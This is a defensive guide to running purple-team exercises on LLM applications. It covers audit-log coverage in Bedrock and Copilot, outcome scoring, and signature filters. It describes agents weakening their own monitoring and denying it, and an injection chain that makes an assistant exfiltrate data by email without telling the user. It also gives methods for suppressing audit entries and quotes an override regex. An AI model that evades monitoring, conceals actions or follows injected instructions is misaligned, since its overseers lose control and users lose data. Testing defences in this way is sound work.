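Bedrock doesn't log model calls until the customer chooses where to store the logs and turns logging on, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. Copilot's audit log needs no such setup if the organisation has auditing enabled, which Microsoft describes as the default for most organisations. The table compares what each log contains.

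| Record | Bedrock, after the customer turns logging on | Copilot's audit log |
|---|---|---|
| User input and model output | Full text, as part of the request and response | Message identifiers without the text |
| Retrieved source | Only as text inside the request | Name, location and sensitivity label of each file, email or other item |
| Full model input | The request that the application sent | No field among those Microsoft lists as common |
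| Guardrail verdict | No separate field | Flags for a suspected attack in the user's prompt or in a retrieved item |
| Tools | Tool calls and results inside the request and response | Names and versions of plugins |
| Identity | The AWS account and role that called the model | The user |

Bedrock's log is therefore better for reading an attack, and Copilot's is better for finding out which files an attack touched.

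Bedrock's log has gaps that a team could easily overlook. It covers calls through one of the service's endpoints, `bedrock-runtime`, but not the same kinds of call through others such as `bedrock-mantle`. Requests larger than 100 KB, roughly 25,000 tokens of English text, don't fit in the log entry, so AWS puts them in separate storage that the customer must have set up. An attacker who hides an instruction in a very long document could produce a request this large. The log also usually records the application's own role, so every user may appear under one name. Bedrock lets the application attach its own labels to a request, which developers could use to add the trace identifier and a code for the user.

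When a model on Bedrock calls a tool that belongs to the application, the application runs the tool and includes the result in its next request to the model. Bedrock logs only what the application sends, so its logs are not independent evidence that the tool ran.

Microsoft stores the text of Copilot prompts and responses in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox, not in the audit log, according to *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026), a guide on Microsoft's community blog. Investigators find this text with a search tool that companies mainly use for legal requests. A keyword search returns only the matching messages, unless the investigator selects an option that adds the rest of the conversation from the 12 hours before and after. A blue team should find out before the exercise who has permission to run these searches, because the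 analysts who watch for alerts may not have it.

Copilot can also save facts about a user as "memories", which it stores separately from the conversation. The organisation's retention rules and legal holds do not cover these memories, and a user can delete them. If an attack plants a false memory, the team should copy it as soon as possible.

Settings can also remove evidence. Administrators can disable audit logs for agents built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making custom assistants, or stop the service from keeping the text of messages. For AI applications from other companies, Microsoft keeps audit logs only if the customer first enables this. It charges by the number of records and keeps them for 180 days.

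### The Copilot audit failure of July 2025

Copilot's audit log was on throughout the summer of 2025, but it was wrong for some requests. On 4 July, while testing a product that relied on the log, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the log showing that Copilot had opened it. Further tests showed that a user could cause this deliberately by phrasing the request in a particular way.

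Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* gives Korman's account of what followed. Korman reported the problem immediately, and by 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed, although Microsoft still listed the report as one it was trying to reproduce. In early August Microsoft said it would release a full fix on 17 August. It rated the flaw "important" but issued no public vulnerability number, and on 14 August it told Korman it had no plans to inform customers. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had reported the same problem about a year earlier.

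Sources describe the faulty record slightly differently. Korman calls the log empty, heise online's *AI assistant* describes an empty entry, and Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) says the entry lacked the file's name. Most likely, Microsoft recorded the conversation but not the file that Copilot used.

Suppose an employee about to join a competitor asked Copilot to summarise a confidential sales plan. An investigator who searched the audit log for the plan would have found nothing and might have concluded that nobody had opened it. The employee's mailbox probably still contained the summary, but the investigator would have needed some other reason to look there. In a purple-team debrief, the same error would have led the blue team to dispute a step that took place.

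The flaw did not give anyone access to additional files, because Copilot can read only what the user is already allowed to read. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) lists it as an AI incident but identifies no specific harm. The lack of identified harm is hard to interpret because the missing log entries would have revealed any misuse. Korman found the problem by accident, so some organisations' logs from before the fix are probably incomplete even if no employee tried to hide anything.

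Office 365 for IT Pros repeated the test with a single request after the fix, and the log included the file details. One success in one run is compatible with a true success rate as low as 21% (Wilson interval), so an organisation that depends on these entries should test more requests itself.

### Who should write the log entry

Korman doesn't give a technical cause. But if the wording of a request could change the log entry, the entry must have depended on how Copilot interpreted the request or composed its answer, not only on whether it had read the file.

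This suggests that the component that performs an action should write the log entry for it. The system that stores the files should record each file it returns. It never receives the user's wording, so the wording can't affect the entry. If an assistant reads from a search index instead of the original files, the index should write the entry because it supplies the text. The same rule applies to a mail server that sends a message or a database that answers a query.

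Korman explains that when an employee opens a file directly, Microsoft logs an ordinary file access, but when Copilot opens it for the employee, the access appears only in Copilot's own type of record. Korman thinks this is correct because the employee didn't open the file. The file store could still write its own entry, naming Copilot as the reader and the employee as the person it acted for.

The rule matters even more for a model's own description of what it did. Suppose that an assistant tells a user it has emailed a report. There may be up to four pieces of evidence, each of which establishes something different:

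| Evidence | Origin | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| "I've sent the report" | The model's answer | The model wrote this sentence |
| A tool call to the email tool | The model's output | The model asked for an email |
| A tool-execution record | The application | The application ran the email tool and received a result |
| A delivery record | The mail server | A message went to a particular address |

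If the only evidence of an email is the model's answer, the model may have invented it, or a guardrail may have blocked the call. It is more worrying when the answer omits an email that was sent. An injection can tell the model to send an email without mentioning it, so the user sees a normal summary while the application and the mail server record a message to a stranger. The teams should compare the answer with the recorded calls for every run and note any action that the answer omits. OpenTelemetry's call identifier can help them match calls, because it can appear both in the model's output and in the tool-execution record. Asking the model afterwards what it did isn't a substitute for these records, because its reply may also be invented or still be influenced by the injected instructions.

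Logs also need protection from the systems they describe. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened its internal monitoring during coding tasks and that one had wrongly denied doing so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. Logs should therefore be kept where an agent cannot reach them. The application's account should be able to add entries but not change or delete them, and a different account should control the logging settings.

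An attacker who gains control of those settings can hide everything they do afterwards. In late August 2025, Datadog's researchers found that four kinds of administrative change to a Copilot Studio agent left no audit record, although Microsoft had documented that they would (Datadog Security Labs, *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, 2026). An attacker with permission to edit an agent could have removed its sign-in requirement, turned off its conversation log and published the new version, then returned as an anonymous visitor to extract the agent's data. The changes would not have been logged, and neither would the conversation, because Copilot records interactions only for users who have signed in.

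Keeping a log of administrative changes separate from the conversation log reduces this danger. AWS records changes to Bedrock's settings in a separate service, CloudTrail. A rule from the security company Elastic, reproduced in detection.fyi's *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified*, uses CloudTrail to raise an alert when someone deletes or changes Bedrock's logging configuration. Administrators sometimes do this for good reasons, such as moving the logs, so someone has to check each alert against planned work.

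### The case against logging everything

A complete log of an assistant's work would contain much of what its users read and write. For an email assistant, this includes messages from people who never agreed to use it. Tool arguments and results can also contain passwords or access keys, and logging copies these into a system that more people may be able to read. An attacker who breaks into the log could get this data without attacking the assistant.

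Logs can also create legal obligations. Office 365 for IT Pros reports a warning from the law firm Redgrave that if a record shows Copilot consulted certain files, the other side in a lawsuit could demand them, even if Copilot opened them only briefly during a search.

Storage costs grow faster than the number of requests might suggest, because an agent usually resends the whole conversation with each model call. An agent that makes ten model calls per task, with inputs averaging 20,000 tokens (about 80 KB), sends 800 KB of input per task, or 80 GB a day for 100,000 daily tasks. Most of this is repetition, so an application can save space by storing each message once and recording which messages each call included. The full input can still be recovered from these records.

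An organisation has several ways to protect the remaining data, and each makes some attack steps harder to reconstruct.

| Option | How it works | Steps that become harder to reconstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Software removes names, addresses, passwords and similar details before it stores the text | A6, if it removes the outside address; A5, if it removes the data that the script read |
| Hashing | Software replaces the text with a short code calculated from it, so identical texts have identical codes | A3, if the application changed the document before calling the model; any step in which the attacker's text is unknown |
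| Short retention | The system deletes records after days or weeks | A2, if the attacker planted the document long before anyone retrieved it |
| Restricted access | Only certain people can read the text, while others see times, tool names and identifiers | A1 and A3, because the evidence is in the text and an analyst must ask for it |

Redaction preserves more evidence if it replaces each sensitive detail with a consistent label. If every mention of one outside email address becomes "address 14", the blue team can still see that the planted document and the outgoing email contained the same address. Keeping the part after the @ sign would also show that the email left the organisation.

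Hashing suits a debrief better than a real investigation because the red team can hash its exact input and search the log for a match, whereas nobody has the original text during a real attack. A match shows that the text arrived unchanged, but a failed search proves little, because adding a space or splitting a document into passages produces completely different hashes. Hashing also protects short, predictable values poorly, since anyone can hash a list of likely email addresses and look for matches. Adding a key to the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

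Records of the attack have to be kept until the debrief is over. If a system deletes records after 30 days, most of the evidence would be gone by TIBER-EU's ten-week deadline for the blue team's report. The organisers can save the test accounts' records separately on the day of each run and keep the normal deletion schedule for all other accounts.

Restricted access loses no information, so it is the best starting point for the text itself, but it slows investigation. If the night analyst has to wait until morning for permission to read a prompt, a two-minute attack will be over long before anyone understands it. The organisation could let a senior analyst open the text in an emergency, and log each time this happens.

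These protections should apply to the red team's test accounts as well as to real users, even though the red team's inputs normally contain invented data. Logging the test accounts in full would make the debrief misleading, because the blue team would have evidence that it would lack in a real attack. The teams should judge each step from the records that the normal settings produce. They can keep a fuller copy to work out why something failed, as long as it doesn't affect the step's outcome.

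### Testing the logs before the exercise

The unique phrase from the planning stage shows whether text reaches the logs, but not whether the application records its actions. Datadog's investigation of Copilot Studio is a good example of how to test that. The researchers created a new agent, made changes that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged, and searched for the matching records. After 30 minutes they had found only two types of event. They waited 24 hours, in case the others were slow to arrive, before concluding that four were missing.

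A team can do the same for an LLM application with a test account and harmless actions:

1. List every record that the planned attack steps should leave, including its fields.
2. Perform each action normally. Ask a question that retrieves a test document, run each tool once, and send a test email to an outside address that the team controls.
3. Wait for the longest delay that the service's documentation gives, then search for each record by its trace identifier and check that the fields have contents.
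4. Repeat the actions under less usual conditions: a document larger than the log's size limit, a tool call that fails, one that a guardrail blocks, and a visitor who has not signed in if the application allows this.
5. Ask for the same file in several differently worded requests. Copilot's audit log would have passed a test that used only an ordinary request.
6. Try to delete a test entry and turn off logging with the application's own account. Both attempts should fail and leave a record.

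A single successful test of an action doesn't show that the service logs it reliably. Microsoft repaired all four missing events in Copilot Studio by October 2025, and Datadog confirmed that they worked. In November, two had stopped appearing reliably. By January 2026 one was appearing only some of the time, and in March Microsoft said it couldn't reproduce the problem. If a service logs an action half the time, one test has a 50% chance of missing the problem, while five tests have about a 3% chance.

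Since logging can fail partway through the exercise, the team should repeat a short version of the test each day and once more at the end. If a record is missing, the organisers can fix the logging and delay the runs that depend on it. If they can't fix it in time, they should write down the gap before the attack begins, so that nobody later mistakes the missing records for evasion by the red team.

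## Deciding whether a step was detected, partial or missed

After the last run, the teams match the red team's run records to the blue team's alerts and logs, then ask the same questions about every step. They should agree on these questions, as well as the expected telemetry, before they look at the logs.

### Matching runs with alerts and logs

The matching has four parts:

1. Align the clocks. Find the harmless test phrase from the planning stage in each log and compare its time with the time the tester sent it. If the mail server's clock is 90 seconds fast, subtract 90 seconds from every entry in that log.
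2. Join the records on identifiers. Collect everything with the run's trace or conversation identifier, and use the document identifier to reach earlier requests. Match on time and account only where there is no identifier.
3. List every alert that could belong to the step, including low-priority alerts and any that came after the agreed time.
4. For each step without an alert, search every log that might contain it.

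Many log entries have two times, one for the event and one for its arrival in the central log store. The teams need the event time to find the run, and the arrival time to judge whether anyone could have acted on the entry.

The ECB recommends the final search in TIBER-EU. *Purple Teams and Threat Resilience Metrics* (2019), by the consultancy Security Risk Advisors, gives an example of what such a search can find. A red team opened a connection from a company's server to an outside machine, and nothing appeared on the monitoring dashboard. With the time and source address from the red team, the blue team found a low-severity alert in a large data store that did not forward such alerts to the dashboard. Under the definitions used here, this counts as a log entry because it never reached anyone who was expected to act on it.

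Champion prefers the blue team to search its own data, since analysts learn from handling records they rarely see. Outside testers sometimes run the search when the blue team lacks the time or knowledge. Whichever team searches, someone from the other should be able to check the result. The ECB asks the blue team to support its account with evidence such as ticket numbers, log references and the alerts themselves. If the blue team reports that nothing was there, it should list the logs it searched. VECTR has a notes field for this, according to Security Risk Advisors' *VECTR Fundamentals* (2026).

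### From questions to an outcome

The teams ask these questions about each run. If a step raised several alerts, they use the best one.

| | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did the step take place, or at least begin before a control stopped it? | Go to 2 | Untested |
| 2 | Did an alert about this step reach someone expected to act on it? | Go to 3 | Go to 5 |
| 3 | Did it arrive within the agreed time? | Go to 4 | Weak alert |
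| 4 | Could the recipient tell from it what to investigate? | Full alert | Weak alert |
| 5 | Could the blue team reconstruct the step from records it can normally search? | Log only | Nothing |

A step was detected if at least the agreed share of its tested runs produced a full alert. It was missed if every run ended in "nothing", and partial otherwise. The teams record separately whether a control blocked each run.

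Every run without a full alert also gets a reason code. The examples come from the earlier attack chain, in which a planted document makes an assistant run a script that steals data.

| Code | What went wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| LATE | The alert or record arrived after the agreed time | The network alert for the outgoing data (A6) appears the next morning. |
| VAGUE | The alert did not identify the suspicious activity | An alert about the database read (A5) mentions only "unusual activity" by a service account. |
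| NO RULE | The blue team had the record but no rule for it | The tool-call log contains the script (A4), but no rule examines scripts. |
| RULE FAILED | A rule existed but did not work | A rule for outgoing data (A6) runs too slowly and stops before it finishes. |
| UNDELIVERED | A notice went to nobody who was expected to act | A guardrail flags the planted document (A3) on a dashboard that nobody watches. |
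| NO RECORD | No system recorded the step | The application does not log retrieved documents (A3). |
| INCOMPLETE | The record lacks a necessary detail | The database log for A5 contains neither the user nor the data returned. |
| OUT OF REACH | The record exists, but the blue team cannot search it | Another department keeps the upload log (A2). |

The distinction between NO RULE and RULE FAILED matters because a failed rule is easy to overlook. The security-testing company Picus analysed more than 338 million simulated attacks on its customers' networks in the first half of 2026. Underhill (2026) reports in *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps* that the company attributed 49% of rule failures to performance problems, up from 24% a year earlier, and 41% to log collection. A team that checked only whether a rule existed would have counted all of these failures as covered. Picus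 tested conventional networks, and the proportions for LLM applications may be quite different.

Question 5 is the hardest to answer honestly, because an engineer who has the red team's notes can pick one database read out of thousands and call it evidence. Champion asks whether the record shows who did what and when. One way to test this is to give the day's records for that account to an analyst who hasn't seen the notes and ask what happened. If the analyst can't find the step, the record is INCOMPLETE and the run ends in "nothing".

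A log that arrives several hours late is useless for stopping an attack, but investigators could still use it to find out which data left the system. The run can therefore count as "log only", with the code LATE, although Champion argues that such a log may as well not exist.

Suppose the teams require full alerts in 90% of runs. In 20 runs of A6, 12 raise a full alert, 5 leave only a log because no rule covers them, and 3 leave nothing. The step is partial, and its entry should read "12 full alerts, 5 NO RULE, 3 NO RECORD". Without the counts, it would look the same as a step that left one log entry in 20 runs and raised no alerts.

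### Why "partial" needs two columns

A step can be partial because the response to each run was incomplete, or because the response was complete but covered only some variants. These invented results show the difference:

| Step | Full alert | Log only | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A4: the model asks to run a script | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| A6: the script sends data out | 10 | 0 | 10 |

For A4, the blue team has all the data it needs and has to write a rule. For A6, it already has a working rule and needs to find out what the ten silent runs had in common. If they all sent the data by email while the other ten used a web upload, the team can describe the gap precisely. So the debrief should record how far the response got in each run and, in a separate column, which variants got that far.

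Security organizations use "partial" in different ways. NetSPI, a security-testing company, calls a result partial when logging or alerts covered only some variants of a test or part of the environment. Sophos, which sells security software, uses "partial detection" for an alert that identifies the attacker's purpose but not the method. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense uses "partial" to rate how well a product covers a technique. For example, it rates Microsoft's monitoring for AI applications as partial against website defacement because the product can raise an alert when a model shares a malicious link.

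A detection that catches one variant of a step but misses another can go unnoticed for years if testers always use the same variant. In 2025 Security Risk Advisors switched many of its tests from the standard Windows programs to its own software, which performed the same actions directly. Its *Enhancing Purple Team Testing with ALLCAPS* (2025) reports that some clients' detections then stopped working. For instance, a rule for newly scheduled tasks had depended on the name of the program that usually creates them, although Windows also logs the creation of the task itself.

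### How existing scales compare

Conventional security testing has several scales for results like these. The most widely known comes from the MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations, in which MITRE runs the same imitation attack against competing vendors' products. MITRE divides each attack into steps and sub-steps, and a sub-step is roughly what this debrief calls a step.

*Seeing Through the Vendor Spin*, in Cyber Defense Magazine, explains that MITRE gave each sub-step one of five results in the 2023 round. "None" meant no data, and "telemetry" meant data without any indication of malice. The other three were increasingly detailed alerts. "General" identified something abnormal, "tactic" added the attacker's purpose, and "technique" added how the attacker did it. For an email assistant, the three alerts might be "suspicious activity", "possible data theft" and "the assistant emailed customer records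 to an outside address". MITRE also marked results that came late, or that appeared only after the vendor had changed its settings and repeated the test.

*Purple Team Assessment* (2026), by the security company SpecterOps, describes a scale with three questions: whether a control stopped the test, whether it raised an alert, and whether the system captured relevant telemetry. SpecterOps runs several variants of each technique to find out how much an attacker must change before a control fails. The security company ReliaQuest used the tool VECTR and reports in *Purple Teaming with Vectr, Cobalt Strike, and MITRE ATT&CK™* that the blue team mainly chooses between blocked, detected and not detected. VECTR can also record which control and rule acted.

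| Scale | Results | A log without an alert | Blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK Evaluations, 2023 | None, telemetry, general, tactic, technique | Telemetry | A separate test |
| ATT&CK Evaluations, 2025 | None, general, tactic, technique, not assessed | None | A separate test |
| NetSPI | Logged, detected, alerted, responded, prevented; also full, partial, none, untested | Logged | One of the results |
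| SpecterOps | Prevention, detection, perception | Perception | One of the results |
| VECTR | Mainly blocked, detected, not detected | No main result of its own | One of the results |

The same word can mean different things in these scales. At NetSPI, "detected" means a system identified an event as possibly malicious, even if nobody received an alert. NetSPI's "alerted" is closer to what this debrief calls "detected". A team that imports old results should convert the ratings based on their definitions rather than their names.

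When a control blocks a step and raises an alert, VECTR's main results also make the team choose which of the two to record. A separate column for blocking avoids this, and SpecterOps similarly asks about blocking as its own question.

### Whether a log without an alert counts as missed

By 2025, MITRE had dropped the "telemetry" category, and a sub-step that raised no alert now counts as "none", which Sophos describes as "no detection, potential visibility". MITRE (2025) said it had shifted the evaluation towards alerts that security staff can act on.

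There is a good case for counting a step as missed if it was only logged. During a real attack nobody has the red team's timeline, so nobody knows which of millions of log entries to read. If the scale gave credit for logs, an organisation that recorded everything and examined nothing would have no missed steps. Two sets of tests found that logs are much more common than alerts. In the Picus tests, as Underhill reports, the average score for logging rose from 54% to 58% in a year while the score for alerts stayed at 14%. In more than 160 purple-team exercises, Security Risk Advisors (2026) found that bulk downloads from SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, left a log in 70% of cases and raised an alert in 24%. Both companies sell security testing, and both sets of results come from conventional systems.

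A step that was logged but raised no alert needs a different repair from one that was never logged. If the application logged the script at A4, an engineer can write a rule and test it against the existing entries that afternoon. If it logged nothing, developers first have to change the application, and someone may have to approve the storage of sensitive text. A log also helps once some other alert has started an investigation. Calling both failures "missed" loses this distinction, which the team needs to plan the repairs.

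An alert is not always desirable either. Attackers search through files and folders, but so do most employees. In *MITRE ATT&CK Evals*, the research company Forrester suggests that a security team may reasonably prefer a record of this activity to an alert. The same applies to A3, where the assistant retrieves a document. It may do this thousands of times a day, and an alert each time would bury the other alerts. Some malicious actions may be impossible to distinguish from legitimate ones. According to Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, MITRE dropped one test from its 2025 round because it was difficult to tell an attacker's changes to a sign-in system from an administrator's.

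The teams therefore mark a step as partial if it was logged but raised no alert, and they never combine partial and detected steps in one total. If they agreed before the test that a step should only be logged, they can note that the result was intended. NetSPI's similar label, "accepted risk", removes a finding from the list of things to fix.

### Borderline cases

If a control blocks a step but nobody receives an alert, the detection outcome depends on the log. The step counts as partial if the control logged its verdict and missed if it left no record. NetSPI notes that controls can prevent an attack without logging anything. Champion has typically seen strong prevention with few logs or alerts in purpose-built environments, such as cloud systems with tightly limited permissions.

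Some LLM guardrails already report detection and filtering separately. Prompt Shields, a Microsoft filter for attacks in prompts and documents, returns one value for whether it detected an attack and another for whether it filtered the text. "Detected" here means only that the filter recognised something. According to Microsoft, alerts for blocked jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety rules, come from a different product, Defender for Cloud, which must first receive the filter's verdict. A team should test the connection between the two products, because the alert can fail to arrive even when the filter works.

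**The alert is late.** A late alert makes the run partial, and the teams should record the delay in minutes. *Seeing Through the Vendor Spin* treats a delayed alert as no alert, because ransomware can encrypt a computer before anyone reads the alert. But when an attacker steals data, an alert an hour later can still lead someone to close the account before the attacker returns. The time limit should differ between steps. Microsoft's *Alerts for AI workloads (Preview)* says that alerts that require network traffic analysis may take longer than alerts about suspicious processes, so using the same limit for A4 and A6 would probably be too generous for one or too strict for the other.

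**The alert has an unrelated cause.** According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, Microsoft's monitoring can raise an alert when someone reaches an AI application through Tor, a network that hides a user's location. A red team working through Tor could trigger this alert during every prompt injection, even though the monitoring detected none of them. The teams can ask whether the alert would still have appeared if the tester had sent an ordinary question. If so, it does not count towards detecting the injection.

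An alert can also be triggered by the attack step but report something other than the behavior being tested. Champion describes a test of password guessing in which the alert only flagged the guessing tool as a suspicious file. That alert may be useful against an attacker with the same tool, but it would not fire if the attacker used another. In this debrief it counts as a weak alert, with the code VAGUE.

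**Nobody opens the alert.** If the alert appeared in a queue that an analyst was supposed to check, at a priority the analyst was supposed to open, the monitoring worked. The step counts as detected, and the teams record the failure to respond separately. NetSPI also separates "alerted" from "responded". If staff instructions allow analysts to ignore alerts of that priority, the alert did not reach anyone expected to act on it, and the step is coded UNDELIVERED.

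This rule is generous when there are too many alerts to open. Forrester found that one product in an earlier MITRE evaluation raised over a million alerts in three attack scenarios, while another raised more than 5,000 of high or critical severity. The teams should compare the number of alerts in the queue with the number that analysts on duty normally open within the agreed time. If the alert would have been too far down the queue to be opened in that time, it is also UNDELIVERED.

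**Only a later step raises an alert.** The alert counts only for the step that caused it. An alert about outgoing data at A6 does not make the injection at A4 detected, even if an analyst later follows the trace back to it. A4 is partial, because the analyst could reconstruct the injection from the trace. An alert on an earlier step does not count for a later one either. For example, Security Risk Advisors does not count an alert about a malicious program as detection of the program's later communication with the attacker.

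Some products combine related events into one alert. In the 2025 evaluation, Forrester found that products from CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET produced only a handful of alerts per scenario because they grouped related activity into single cases. Such an alert can count for several steps if it identifies each of them and arrives within each step's time limit.

**An earlier control stops the step from running.** The step is untested. For example, if a guardrail removes the instructions at A3, then A4, A5 and A6 don't run, and the exercise doesn't show whether monitoring would have detected them. MITRE's 2023 prevention tests, which contained 129 steps in 13 sequences, had this limitation. MITRE stopped a sequence as soon as a product blocked any step, so a product that blocked the first step might have missed all the later ones.

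A blocked step still counts as detected, partial or missed, because the blue team could have noticed the attempt. If the script tries to open an outside connection at A6 and the firewall blocks it, A6 receives one of these outcomes. If the script crashes before it tries, A6 is untested.

Failures of the test itself also belong under "untested". Prelude Security's testing platform, for example, has separate result codes for a test that timed out and for a machine that reported nothing. Without such codes, a team could easily record a broken test as missed, or a machine that reported nothing as blocked.

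### What a percentage can hide

Managers usually want a single number, and Security Risk Advisors recommends the share of tests that an organisation passes, so 12 passes in 25 tests give a score of 48%. The firm suggests tracking this score over time. *The Road to Benchmarked MITRE ATT&CK Alignment* (2022) describes a common set of tests that the firm published for comparing organisations. The score can be informative when the tests stay the same. But if the team adds ten easy tests and passes them all, the score rises to 63% (22 of 35) without any improvement in the defences.

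The score also doesn't show why detection failed. Thirteen failures might need thirteen new rules or one repaired log source. A short list of counts can include the reasons and is nearly as easy to read: "Of six steps, two were detected, three were partial (two NO RULE, one LATE) and one was missed (NO RECORD)." The list should also include untested steps, since leaving them out would raise the share of detected steps.

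In the 2023 evaluation, many product vendors counted a step as detected if their product detected any one of its sub-steps. There were 19 steps and 143 sub-steps, so a product could miss 124 sub-steps, or 87%, and its vendor could still claim complete detection. *Seeing Through the Vendor Spin* found that one vendor claimed 100% when its product had detected 67% of the sub-steps. It also found that another vendor's score for useful alerts rose from 78% to 98% after that vendor changed its settings and repeated the test.

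SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* reports that several of the eleven vendors again advertised rates of 100% in particular categories. Sophos advertises detection of all 90 sub-steps and discloses in a footnote that this was in the run after configuration changes. MITRE openly permits this run, and vendors can use it to correct genuine mistakes in their setup. A debrief should keep the original test result and put any retest in a new column.

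Forrester's *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* suggests that vendors with perfect scores may be showing only favourable results, using settings that would be unrealistic in practice, or treating the evaluation as a competition. The unrealistic settings are the most relevant to a debrief. A blue team can detect every attack by alerting on every event, but its analysts will soon stop reading the alerts. In 2024 MITRE began adding harmless background activity to its evaluations and counting alerts. In a 2025 test that contained only harmless actions, products from Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos each blocked at least one. The debrief should report the number of detected steps alongside the number of alerts that ordinary users triggered during the exercise.

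NetSPI also objects that evaluations usually test a technique in one way, and readers then assume that a product which passed covers the whole technique. It argues that coverage can only be estimated by trying many procedures and recording the differences. This is especially important for prompt injection because A2, A3 and A4 share one ATLAS code. If the team detects one injection in an email and colours that code green on a chart, the chart will suggest that the team also detects injections in shared files, web pages and every other wording. It is safer to write "detected in 9 of 10 runs of two email variants". The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Test & Evaluation* similarly reserves the top level of its scale for testing programmes to teams that try several versions of a technique, including evasive ones.

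### Why step results do not give a chain result

An attack chain counts as detected if at least one of its steps raises a full alert. This makes a chain easier to detect than any single step, but how much easier depends on whether the alerts fail together.

Suppose a chain has three steps and the blue team detects each one half the time. If the detections are independent, the chance of missing all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so the team detects the chain in 87.5% of runs.

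Now suppose all three alerts need the same log source, which works in half the runs, and all three appear whenever the source works. The team still detects each step half the time, but it now detects the chain only half the time, because in any run either all three alerts appear or none do.

Most cases lie between these two. If the shared source works in a share *c* of runs, the team detects each step in a share *p* of runs, and the rules are otherwise independent, the share of chains detected over *k* steps is:

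c × (1 − (1 − p/c)ᵏ)

If the source works in 60% of runs and the team detects each of three steps in 50% of runs, the team misses each step in one-sixth of the runs where the source works. If those misses are independent, the chance of detecting at least one step is 0.6 × (1 − (1/6)³), or 59.7%. Adding rules cannot raise this above 60%, because every rule needs the source.

LLM applications are quite exposed to this problem, since one trace may supply the evidence for the retrieval, the model's response and the tool call. If an organisation keeps a random 10% of its traces and its rules read only those, the rules will detect at most about 10% of attack chains, however many rules it has. An alert from the mail server or the firewall would be more useful than another rule on the same trace, because it could still fire when the trace is missing.

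Alerts can also complement each other. If a text filter detects forceful injections and a tool-call rule detects subtle ones, two alerts that each work half the time could together cover every run. If three steps are each detected in 50% of runs, the share of runs with at least one detection could therefore be anywhere from 50% to 100%, and the step results alone can't narrow that range.

The only way to narrow this range is to run the whole chain repeatedly and count the runs that raise at least one full alert. If 12 of 20 complete runs do, the rate is 60%, with a Wilson interval of 39% to 78%. This would be good evidence that the 87.5% estimate was too high and that the alerts tend to fail together. The team can then check whether the eight runs without a full alert have something in common, such as a missing trace.

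The count should also separate chains detected before the harm from chains detected after it. A chain whose only alert comes at A6 may count as detected every time, even though the data has already left.

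## What signature-based detection catches and misses

When a step has the code NO RULE, the quickest fix is usually a signature, a rule that matches known text or patterns. An engineer can copy a phrase from the red team's input and write a rule for it. But the rule may miss the same attack in different words, and it may flag harmless text that contains the phrase.

### How a signature works

Most text signatures are regular expressions, which are search patterns that allow parts of the text to vary. Software flags or blocks any input that matches one. *Isolating LLM Alignment from Regex* (Maiorano, 2026) lists the nine patterns of a simple filter for LLM applications. One of them, `ignore.*prior.*instructions`, matches any text that contains these three words in this order, with anything between them. It would catch "ignore all prior instructions", but it would also flag "don't ignore the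 prior tenant's instructions for the boiler" and miss "disregard everything you've been told so far". Another pattern looks for the word "grandmother", because users are known to ask the model to play a grandmother who reveals forbidden information. It could also flag a request for a poem for a grandmother's birthday.

Signatures work by matching characters. On a conventional network, an attacker often needs a particular command or file, which a rule can look for. A model responds to meaning, so an attacker can word the same instruction in many ways. A sentence with six parts, each of which can be phrased in five ways, has 5⁶, or 15,625, versions. The attacker can also reorder the parts, translate them, encode them or split them between two documents. A team can keep adding patterns, but each one covers only wordings that someone has thought of, and looser patterns match more harmless text.

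### Where signatures work well

Attackers often reuse text that has worked before. If the same hidden instruction arrives in emails to 300 employees, a signature written after the first report can find the rest. Even newly generated text may have fixed parts. *The Infinite Mutation Engine?* (2026) examined 100 LLM-generated versions of each stage of a malicious program. In two of the stages, one short sequence of code appeared in all 100 versions, because the LLM had not changed the parts that connected to other components. No stage needed more than three signatures to cover every version. This was a best case, since the researchers chose the signatures after seeing all the versions, and it concerns program code instead of prompts. But a prompt injection that steals data may also keep the same address for receiving the data, because a new address takes more work to set up than a new wording.

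Signatures also suit text whose form the defenders already know. Many access keys have a fixed beginning and length, so a rule can find one in a model's answer or an outgoing email. Defenders can also plant a marker, such as a unique string in a fake customer record that no legitimate task should use. If the string turns up in a tool call, the record has gone somewhere it shouldn't. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to trace data through AI agents, and exact matching found the planted marker in all 15 scenarios that depended on one. Exact matching misses the record if the model summarises it and leaves the string out.

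Searching for text takes very little computing power, and the alert can quote the phrase that matched, so an analyst knows immediately why it appeared. Simple rules can also raise few false alarms on ordinary text. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested a set of keyword rules on 3,918 prompts, about half of them attacks. The rules caught only 3.5% of the attacks but flagged none of the harmless prompts. On a separate set of 1,472 harmless prompts, most of them about security or the behaviour of AI models, the rules flagged 337, or 23%. The same signature could therefore raise no false alarms for a sales team but a great many for a security team.

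### Maiorano's test of a text filter

The most detailed measurement of how rewording affects a text filter comes from June 2026. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, built four simulated LLM applications that differed only in their defences:

- The first had no defences.
- The second had a text filter with eight patterns for well-known attacks.
- The third had budget controls: a cap on the length of answers, a list of permitted models, and a limit of five requests per second from one sender.
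- The fourth combined the filter and the budget controls. It also required a login to view its list of tools and removed passwords and personal data from its text.

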